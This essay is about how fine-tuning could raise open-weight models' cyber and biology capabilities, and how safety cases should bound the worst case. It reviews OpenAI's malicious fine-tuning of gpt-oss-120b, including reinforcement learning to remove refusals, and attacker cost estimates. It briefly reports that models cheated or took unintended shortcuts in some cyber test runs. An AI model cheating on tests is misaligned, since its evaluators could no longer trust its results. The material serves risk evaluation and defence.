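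*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which an agent works from one complete virtual computer and tries to take control of another. Each of the ten targets has a list of checkpoints, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The best of ten commercial models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and in preliminary trials none took full control of any target. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a price limit, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

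They didn't fine-tune any of the models, but their test could be used to measure the effect of fine-tuning. A developer could give a model the same targets before and after training, and record the checkpoints it reached and the targets it fully took over. The checkpoints would show which stages had improved, and the takeovers would show whether the model had improved enough to complete the attack. The developer would need to start from a stronger model than those in the table, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss-120b on CTF challenges.

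## What did OpenAI's attempt to build a worst-case model find?

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither copy had reached the High threshold.

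This experiment is more relevant to safety cases than most of the work on small models. The model, gpt-oss-120b, scored nearly as well on general tests as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models at the time, and the researchers trained it with the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

### The imagined attacker

The study's hypothetical attacker has skilled engineers, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They can do a lot of further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

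At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, $1 million would pay for about 330,000 H100-hours, roughly a sixth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train the model. The full 2.1 million would cost a little over $6 million, so an attacker near the top of the seven-figure range would be limited more by expertise and data than by computing. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing their own training took, and OpenAI's model card leaves cost estimates for later. The seven-figure budget therefore describes the assumed attacker and shouldn't be read as the cost of the results.

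Wallace and colleagues note that a model could acquire the same skills without anyone intending harm, as a by-product of training for general science or security work, which is the kind of training the security firm does. They didn't study AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to High there and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

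### How they trained the two copies

Both copies began from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers first removed refusals, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. They then trained each copy in its own subject. Because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, the researchers expected improvements in particular skills but no dramatic change in general ability.

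During training, the biology copy used a web browser, alternating between reasoning, searching and reading. Its tasks came from public sets of biology questions, OpenAI's private sets, and browsing exercises used for OpenAI's Deep Research product. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained the copy to find them. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data.

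The researchers trained the cyber copy on 264 CTF challenges, in a command-line environment with common security tools and a browser. The challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests of their own. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and another asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, ask the model to find what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses experts' unpublished ones.

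The table gives scores in percent. The three rival open-weight models had no browser and no malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before MFT | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browser and biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
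| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

The largest gain by far was on the long-form questions, the only test where the original model often refused to answer. Removing refusals raised the score on that test from zero to 62.5% but had little or no effect on the other three tests. The researchers attribute most of the biology improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals.

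Averaged over the four tests, the final model scored about 6 points higher than the version that had only had its refusals removed. This difference is the study's closest equivalent to capability uplift. The browser contributed about 4 points and the biology training about 2, though Wallace and colleagues don't separate the effect of having a browser from the effect of being trained to use one.

Some of the uplift may only make up for performance lost when the researchers removed refusals. On ProtocolQA, the score fell by 4 points with that removal, then rose by 5.7 with the browser and the biology training. The net gain over the original model was 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108. The protocols with inserted errors were meant to improve performance on this test.

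Human experts still did better at correcting protocols. According to OpenAI's model card, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates on ProtocolQA was 42%, compared with 28.2% for the fine-tuned model. On TroubleshootingBench, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, and the model scored 25.7%. The model did much better on tacit knowledge. It scored 75.7%, above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but below the 80% that experts reached when their most common answer was used. On the long-form questions, it scored more than three times the expert level of about 20%. A model can therefore score like an expert on a written test about hazardous biology and still be poor at working out why an experiment failed.

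The comparison with o3 was similar. The fine-tuned model was level with o3 on the long-form questions and well behind it on both protocol tests. On tacit knowledge, the study's text puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead, but the chart shows it 1.2 points behind. Zhang also reads it as 1.2 points behind, and the model card lists o3 as the best performer. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

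SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests covering pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did, on average, about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the model manually and on longer design tasks, and judged it less reliable than o3 overall.

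### What the release added

Since a developer can't withdraw published weights, Wallace and colleagues paid particular attention to marginal risk, meaning how much more a malicious user could do with gpt-oss than with models already available. On most tests, at least one open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without a browser. They concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

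The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored 4.6 points above the best rival even before fine-tuning, a statistically significant lead that fine-tuning widened to 7.3 points. This test comes closest to measuring the practical knowledge that papers leave out, so the lead matters more than a few points on a multiple-choice exam would. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools, and the gap might have been smaller if they had.

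The researchers acknowledge that marginal risk also has a weakness. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by this standard even as the series reaches High or Critical. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well.

### The cyber results

Training on CTF challenges barely helped. The cyber copy scored slightly higher than the original model on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card, which counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts.

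The researchers also tried the models on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. No model completed any of them without hints. The sources disagree about the results with hints. According to the model card, no model solved a range even then, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero "unless they were given hints". Because every model scored zero without hints, those runs couldn't detect a small improvement.

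To raise the CTF score, the researchers also tried SFT on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of the additional methods added more than 4 points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

They then estimated what persistence alone could achieve, by fitting a curve to the model's success rate over repeated attempts:

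pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much each retry helps. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 20% chance per attempt would have more than a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. A lower α means the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same challenges. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges only after 367 attempts.

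The researchers call this a naive estimate. If they fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge that the model card describes, the estimate extrapolates to more than twenty times as many. They think a well-resourced group could make 367 attempts offline, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If each attempt took 20,000 tokens and 20 minutes, the 367 attempts would cost about $50 per challenge at the prices used earlier, mostly for the computers, so money would hardly be an obstacle.

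### Why cyber barely moved

Removing refusals and letting the model browse had helped most in biology, but removing refusals couldn't raise its cyber score because the original model never refused those tests. Browsing helped very little. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something that advanced the task in only 4%.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in these general skills, so it isn't surprising that training on CTF challenges added little.

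That explanation fits the earlier CTF experiments, in which small models gained a lot partly because they started out unable to use their tools properly, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss had reached its limit. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement training mainly taught a model to recover from its own errors, and many of the failures here involved poor recovery. A larger or more varied set of exercises might have reduced them. We can't determine from a study with 264 challenges whether the model had little left to gain from training or had already learned most of what this dataset offered.

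### Half the biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and compared the two. o4-mini performs about as well on general tests, but OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, although the researchers had expected it to do worse.

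OpenAI's researchers infer that reducing the biology text in gpt-oss's training data was not an easy way to make the model safer. They also suggest, more tentatively, that attackers may not get a quick gain by training the model on the text that was left out.

The second inference is weak. If a fact appears in a hundred papers, halving the collection leaves about fifty from which a model can still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues' far more thorough filtering did lower their models' scores. Wallace and colleagues didn't try adding the missing text back, which they list among the methods that might have produced a more capable model.

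Some evidence from another kind of model also counts against the inference. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may recover harmful abilities in models of biological sequences whose developers had filtered the training data. The result may not carry over to a language model such as gpt-oss.

### How much the researchers may have missed

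Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their datasets were fairly small and covered some skills poorly. The cyber set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their supporting software was basic, without the specialised tools or teams of cooperating agents that had improved results elsewhere.

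OpenAI tested one way of using more computing on biology, in which many copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer is chosen. This didn't improve the score on tacit knowledge, but we can infer little from that about whether longer training or better data would.

The measurements are also uncertain, because some confidence intervals are several points wide and most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for the steps that would hold an attacker back. OpenAI's engineers and private data were probably better than most attackers could assemble, but attackers who have the model's weights can keep trying for years. The study is strong evidence of what a very capable team could achieve in one attempt, but weaker evidence of how capable attackers could eventually make the model.

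### What METR asked for

OpenAI had outside experts review the method before the release, including METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR read an early draft with results for a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a description of the training data, and records of what that model had done, and then questioned the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

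METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published a chart for one test |
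| State what computing, expertise and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Its table adds up to eight of the 17 implemented, though METR notes that OpenAI reported nine. OpenAI's own summary, which covers every outside reviewer, gives a figure of 11 of 22.

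OpenAI rejected a few urgent suggestions from the wider group. One was to measure how much an open model could help someone who also uses a stronger closed model, by answering what the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that this comparison would reveal little, because the test questions were harmless stand-ins and its closed models already answered most of them. That is a fair point about those tests, but it doesn't address how much an open model could help with requests that closed models do refuse.

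The missing criteria are the more serious gap. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's rating might therefore have depended on that test, and METR asked what score would count as High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had set them.

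In the notation used earlier, outsiders can see the study's estimate of c(M + T), but not H. They can check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, but not how far below the High threshold it was. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold.

METR also identified a case that the review didn't cover and OpenAI's threat model excluded. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker could heavily retrain the model for its own research and then publish the new weights. Someone with few resources could then download a model that they could never have trained. Wallace and colleagues tested only what one attacker could do alone, starting from OpenAI's release. A safety case for an open-weight model also has to consider what people can build from each other's modified versions.

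The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### What has dated

When the study came out, every model OpenAI had tested was well below High in cyber operations, and o3 was a reasonable yardstick, but it no longer is. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as High. GPT-6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Astra, has since received a Critical rating, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

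OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology before it released gpt-oss. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, with no special biology training, had scored 44.1% on what appears to be TroubleshootingBench, compared with 32.2% for o3 and 36.4% for a strong human expert. A fine-tuned model that stays below o3 is now well behind the frontier, but a developer can no longer infer much about a newer model from a comparison with o3.

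The finding that cyber training adds little may also be out of date. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of that lead could come from fewer refusals. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive security requests, while the standard version, with its safeguards on, completed 1.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated at the same level as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6-Cyber at the same level as Astra, so the extra training did not change the ratings.

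The study's conclusion about gpt-oss-120b itself is less out of date, because the published weights haven't changed. But the supervised examples in the cyber experiment came from a precursor of o3, and an attacker in late 2026 could collect such examples from much stronger models.

There is no known repeat of the study on a 2026 model. The version that Wallace and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 still concerns gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before a developer releases a model's weights. The developer of a more capable open model, such as Kimi-K3.1-Pro, would have to run that test itself, because a result for gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence of how a model with twenty times as many active parameters would respond to the same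 training.

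## Why might cyber skill respond to fine-tuning more than biological skill?

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs many tasks and a reliable way to grade each attempt. Hacking seems to supply both more easily than biology, so a customer might get further by training a model in cyber operations. Wei and colleagues made the cyber half of this argument, calling the field "uniquely suited" to agents that improve through repeated attempts. The argument has four premises:

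1. Most cyber tasks have a cheap and reliable verifier.
2. An attacker can copy the practice environment and reset it after a failure.
3. The supply of practice tasks is unlimited.
4. Success happens inside the computer.

Biology looks worse on every count. Experiments are slow and expensive, researchers seldom publish their failures, and many steps need hands and materials.

For the same money, a model could get far more practice at hacking than at laboratory work. At the 12 cents for 20 minutes assumed earlier, $50,000 would pay for the computer time for about 417,000 short hacking attempts. If a laboratory experiment costs $500, the same money buys 100. Experiments often return measurements as well as a pass or fail, which narrows the gap in how much the model can learn, but it can't learn from an experiment until the experiment has finished.

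### Checking an attack

Answers to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges can be checked exactly, but success against real software is harder to verify. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement training on known bugs in real programs. The model had to produce an input that triggered a particular bug. A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader had to check that the input had triggered the intended bug.

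One existing method checks that an input crashes the original program but not the repaired version. It gives wrong answers when the repair is incomplete or when programmers changed something else at the same time. Language model graders gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead had a program compare the type and location of each crash with those in the original bug report. This check is consistent and takes few resources to run, but building it took some engineering.

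Models can also cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules or took unintended shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber test runs. If a grader counted such runs as successes, training would reinforce the shortcuts. One precaution, described in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), is to separate the scoring system from the computer the model works on.

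Long attacks can also have a verifier if they take place in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones and score the model on how many it reaches. A trainer could use the same milestones to give the model partial credit.

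Stealth on a live network is much harder to grade, because defenders may quietly watch an intruder instead of cutting off its access, and the intruder may not know it has been detected. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulations in which other AI models monitor the network and respond to the attack. Training in such a simulation could penalise detection, but the model would learn to evade the simulated defenders, and a real security team may look for different signs.

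Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence that models improve more slowly at evading detection than at carrying out attacks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that average success on multi-stage attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, while success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. But evasion was one of three areas in a suite of just 22 short challenges, and OpenAI may not have trained Astra to evade detection.

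### Second tries and the supply of tasks

Practice environments for single puzzles are easy to make. Zhuo and colleagues wrote software that builds one in half a second on average, while an expert working by hand can take up to an hour. A realistic network takes more work to design, but software can copy it afterwards.

Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who has studied a target could also build an imitation of it and train a model on the imitation. The security firm is well placed to do this because its records describe its clients' networks. But the imitation won't reproduce everything the defenders do, and the attacker may not get a second try on the real network.

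Training tasks are plentiful for some cyber skills but not for others. In 2025, Muzsai and colleagues wrote that cybersecurity datasets often did not contain many tasks with objective answers. Xiaomi could draw on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that searches open-source software for flaws, but it reports that no other security task is available in such numbers. The third premise is therefore close to true for triggering known bugs, but not for finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems or for avoiding detection.

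Xiaomi's results show how far practice on one skill may extend to others. The table compares the company's previous large model with its two new models, the smaller of which is Flash. All scores are Xiaomi's own.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known bugs | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro: triggering complex bugs | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
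| ExploitBench: progress through the stages of an attack on a flaw | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym: turning flaws into working attacks | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE: long software-engineering tasks | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

The two new models are equally good at triggering known bugs, the skill they practised, but the larger one does three times as well at turning flaws into working attacks. A near-perfect score on the practised skill is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do the harder task of building attacks.

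These gains don't measure the effect of customer fine-tuning. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement training for the Pro model, and only 4% of the tasks were in cybersecurity. If costs were proportional to the number of tasks, the cyber part would have cost about $104,000, twice the medium budget. But much of the cyber improvement may have come from better general skill at programming and long tasks, since the software-engineering score rose almost as much as the CyberGym score.

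### Biology that a program can check

A program can check some biological answers, as it did the molecules that ether0 proposed, so the contrast between the domains is also too sharp on the biology side. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss partly on a public set of cloning problems, which involve planning how to cut and join pieces of DNA. They also used protocols into which another model had inserted errors, so the right answers were known in advance.

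Experts can make such problems too, but slowly. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out unpublished protocols they had used, introduced errors, and described what the errors would cause. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52, with three questions on each.

A model can be graded on finding an inserted error because the answer is known, but a model that finds it may still be unable to fix a real failed experiment. A real failure can have several causes, and the record may not mention any of them. *MiMo-V2.6* lists scientific research among the fields where reliable checks are hard to design.

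Both domains therefore contain work that is easy to check and work that isn't.

| Domain | Quick, reliable check | No quick, reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Recovering a hidden string; triggering a known bug | Staying unnoticed on a live network |
| Biology | Analysing a DNA sequence; finding an inserted error in a protocol | Explaining a new laboratory failure; carrying out a procedure by hand |

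Biology done entirely on a computer may respond well to fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The verifier argument therefore applies to checkable tasks in either field, and it supports a larger effect on cyber skill only to the extent that such tasks make up more of a cyber attacker's work than of a biological attacker's.

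### Why OpenAI found the opposite

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, biology scores rose more than cyber scores, even though the cyber training used CTF challenges with clear verifiers. But most of the biology gain came from fewer refusals and from browsing, and the remaining 2 points or so are too few to show which domain responds more to fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small effect of the cyber training to gpt-oss's earlier training in tool use and long tasks. Xiaomi's results are consistent with this. Its previous model was poor at long software tasks, and as its successors improved at those, they also improved at hacking. A customer who starts with a model that is already good at long tasks would not get the part of the hacking gain that comes from improving at them.

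The small training set may also have limited OpenAI's gains. OpenAI used 264 challenges, while OSS-Fuzz offers more than a hundred times as many bugs. If so, the study tested how much a verifier helps when the model has few tasks to practice on, while the argument depends on having many. Xiaomi's gains were larger, but the company changed so much else at the same time that they don't show whether the number of tasks matters.

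OpenAI's use of pass@12 for the cyber tests may also have hidden some improvement. If a model's chance of solving a challenge on one attempt doubles from 30% to 60%, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12) rises only from 98.6% to nearly 100%. Reinforcement training mostly improves reliability on a single attempt, which pass@12 largely does not measure.

The explanation about refusals and browsing has the best support, because the researchers tested versions of the model with and without them. The others are guesses about why cyber scores stayed flat, and the study can't distinguish between them. Its result is good evidence that a verifier and a few hundred puzzles aren't enough to make a strong model much better at hacking, but it doesn't refute the verifier argument.

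### Scores, attackers and thresholds

People comparing the two domains often mistake a change in test score for a change in what an attacker can do, or for movement towards a capability threshold. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on capture-the-flag challenges and from 40% to 45% on laboratory troubleshooting. The cyber score has risen four times as much, but the tests differ in difficulty, so a one-point gain doesn't represent the same improvement on both.

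The 5-point gain in biology could help attackers more than the 20-point gain in cyber. Someone attacking a copy of a program could have retried with the original model, so the 20 points might save them only some computing. The 5 points might solve a problem that regularly stops novices. But they might not help at all if novices fail because of poor laboratory technique, which is one possible reading of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

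For a safety case, the gain matters in relation to the margin below the threshold:

share of margin used = [c(M + T) − c(M)] / (H − c(M))

If the thresholds correspond to scores of 90% in cyber and 44% in biology, the 20-point gain from cyber training uses 40% of the 50-point margin. The 5-point gain from biology training uses 125% of the 4-point margin, which takes the model over the threshold. The safety case can therefore fail in the domain that responds less to fine-tuning. OpenAI already rates Astra Critical in cyber operations and has no higher cyber threshold for fine-tuning to cross.

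### Training a model or waiting for a better one

Cyber ability has also been rising quickly without customer fine-tuning. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

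This gives a way to express a gain from fine-tuning as time spent waiting for a better model:

equivalent wait = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

If fine-tuning lengthened a model's horizon by half, the gain would equal 4.7 × log₂ 1.5 months of progress, or a little under three months. There seems to be no published measurement of a model's horizon before and after cyber fine-tuning, so the actual gain is unknown. AISI's estimates are also uncertain because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

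Other tests also show large gains from one model to another. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22. In Irregular's test on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, a difference of 23 percentage points. By comparison, the CTF-Dojo training raised small models' scores by less than 12 points on easier tests, and the gain for gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from chance.

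An attacker who wants open weights has to wait a little longer for the cyber skill of closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It also warns that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

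So far, general progress in cyber seems to have outweighed what fine-tuning has added to a strong model. But the two aren't fully separate, because developers such as Xiaomi include cyber tasks in their own training. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second network attack that the earlier version could not. The rise from three to six could be due to chance, and AISI doesn't explain what changed between the versions.

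These measurements also leave out active defenders, so they may overstate progress against well-protected networks. Any gain from customer fine-tuning adds to the developer's own improvements. A safety case for a new model therefore can't dismiss fine-tuning on the grounds that the next model will be better still, since customers may be able to fine-tune that one too.

In biology, the gain from specialised training looks larger relative to general progress. On what appears to be the same test of unpublished protocols, GPT-5.5 scored about 12 points higher than o3, which was released a year earlier, and the specialised model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored another 9 points above GPT-5.5. Some of those 9 points may come from fewer refusals, but the comparison is still a reason not to assume that fine-tuning matters less in biology than in cyber.

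### An experiment to compare the two domains

Researchers could settle the question by removing the refusals from a strong open-weight model and training three copies of it, one on cyber tasks, one on biology tasks and one on unrelated work of similar length. They would then test the original and the three copies in both domains, with the same tools. If cyber training improved biology scores as much as biology training did, the gain would be in general skill.

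Giving each copy the same number of graded attempts would show how well each domain responds to practice, while giving each the same amount of money to spend on training, including tasks and graders, would show what a customer could achieve. Repeating the training with 250, 2,500 and 25,000 tasks would test whether OpenAI's cyber set was too small.

The researchers would train only on tasks with verifiers but test on all four kinds of work in the table above, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They would match the tests by how often the original model succeeds and how long human experts take. They would report success rates for one attempt and within twelve attempts.

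The tests would need to be larger than most existing ones. If success rates are near 50% and each model makes one attempt per task, the difference between two domains' gains has a standard error of about

1 / √n

where n is the number of tasks of each kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the researchers would need about 800 tasks of each kind. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks has 96, and TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions. About 200 would be enough to detect a 20-point difference, which may be more realistic for the tasks that people have to grade by hand.

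If fine-tuning raised scores equally on checkable tasks in both domains and less on other tasks, the difference would come from whether answers can be checked, and developers should worry about fine-tuning for DNA analysis as much as for triggering bugs. If cyber scores rose more than biology scores on checkable tasks, the cause would have to be something else, such as the overlap between hacking and the programming that models already do well.

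## How should a safety case estimate the fine-tuned worst case?

A developer can't wait for that experiment before deciding whether to let customers fine-tune a model. It has to estimate the worst result in each domain, mostly from its own training runs. The safety case must show that, for every customer with a budget of at most b,

c(M) + u(b) + e + m < H

Here c(M) is the helpful-only model's score with the best prompts and tools the testers found, and u(b) is the most that training could add within budget b. The term e is an allowance for statistical error, and m is a margin for methods the testers didn't try. H is still the capability threshold. The numbers below are invented.

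| | Current model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only score, c(M) | 41 | 50 |
| Uplift at budget b, u(b) | 6 | 6 |
| Statistical error, e | 5 | 5 |
| Margin for untried methods, m | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 56 | 65 |
| Threshold, H | 60 | 60 |

The current model passes. The successor's best score after training would be 56, below the threshold of 60, but it fails because the developer can't rule out that a customer could push it past 60. Nobody has shown that a customer could do this, but the burden of proof is on the developer because, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* puts it, a safety case assumes that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

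Better measurement would help only a little. An error allowance of 5 points is about two standard errors on a 400-question test. A 1,600-question test would halve the allowance, but the successor's total would still be 62.5.

There is no formula for m, but a developer could base it on how far outside teams eventually beat its own best scores on earlier models. If the gaps on three earlier models were 1, 2 and 4 points, a margin of 4 would have covered all three, though three models are a small sample.

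The budget b has to include examples, experts and graders as well as computing. A student and an employee of the security firm might each spend $50 on training, but the employee has the firm's records. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of u(b) for each kind of customer, and the safety case passes only if the highest total is below H.

There are five main ways to estimate or limit the uplift, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

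### Acting as the attacker

The most direct method is for the developer to spend the budget b itself on building the most dangerous version it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. This assumes no customer would build a more dangerous version with the same budget. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to such arguments by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, requires the red team, who play the attacker, to be "sufficiently competitive" with real users. A developer usually has better engineers than its customers, but a customer may have better training examples, and someone with open weights has more time.

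The red team also has to divide its budget well. Wei and colleagues distinguish between compute used to improve a model before an attack and compute used during the attack. In their experiment, retrying during the attack helped more than training beforehand, so a red team that spent its whole budget on training could underestimate what an attacker with the same budget could do.

Training that doesn't improve the model is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. *Safety Cases* gives several possible reasons: the examples may be too few or too similar, the training may have gone wrong technically, or the model may be able to do the task in a different way from the examples. A very advanced model might also resist the training.

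The guide's advice, from 2024, is that supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations is the best available test. It treats a failed reinforcement learning run as weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward a model for exploring intelligently. In Chaudhry's later comparison, reinforcement learning improved a model on hard problems where supervised training on the model's own successful attempts did not, so a red team should now try both.

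*Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that testers keep refining the prompts, training and supporting software until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should also know of no other method that would predictably bring a large improvement. OpenAI's cyber experiment came fairly close to this, since none of the extra methods tested added more than 4 points. But diminishing returns from known methods don't limit what a new one could add, so the inequality also includes m.

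The developer should fix H before seeing any results, or it could be tempted to move the threshold. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and leave them unchanged from one model to the next. As a practical compromise, it suggests updating the thresholds regularly and sharing them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

### Extrapolating from smaller budgets

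A cheaper method is to fit a curve to the gains from small training runs and extend it to b. Suppose runs that cost $50, $500 and $5,000 add 0, 2 and 4 points. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 2 points, so

u(b) = 2 × log₁₀(b / $50)

This gives 6 points at the medium budget of $50,000, the figure in the table, and 10 points at the large budget of $5 million. A gain of 10 points brings the current model's total to exactly 60, which isn't below the threshold. So the developer could let customers like the security firm train the model, but not a drug company or government agency with the large budget.

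This method assumes that the trend continues beyond the budgets the developer tested. Extrapolating also magnifies small measurement errors. If the $5,000 run had added 6 points instead of 4, the best-fitting line would predict nearly 9 points at $50,000 and nearly 15 at $5 million. With a 400-question test, chance alone could easily produce that 2-point difference.

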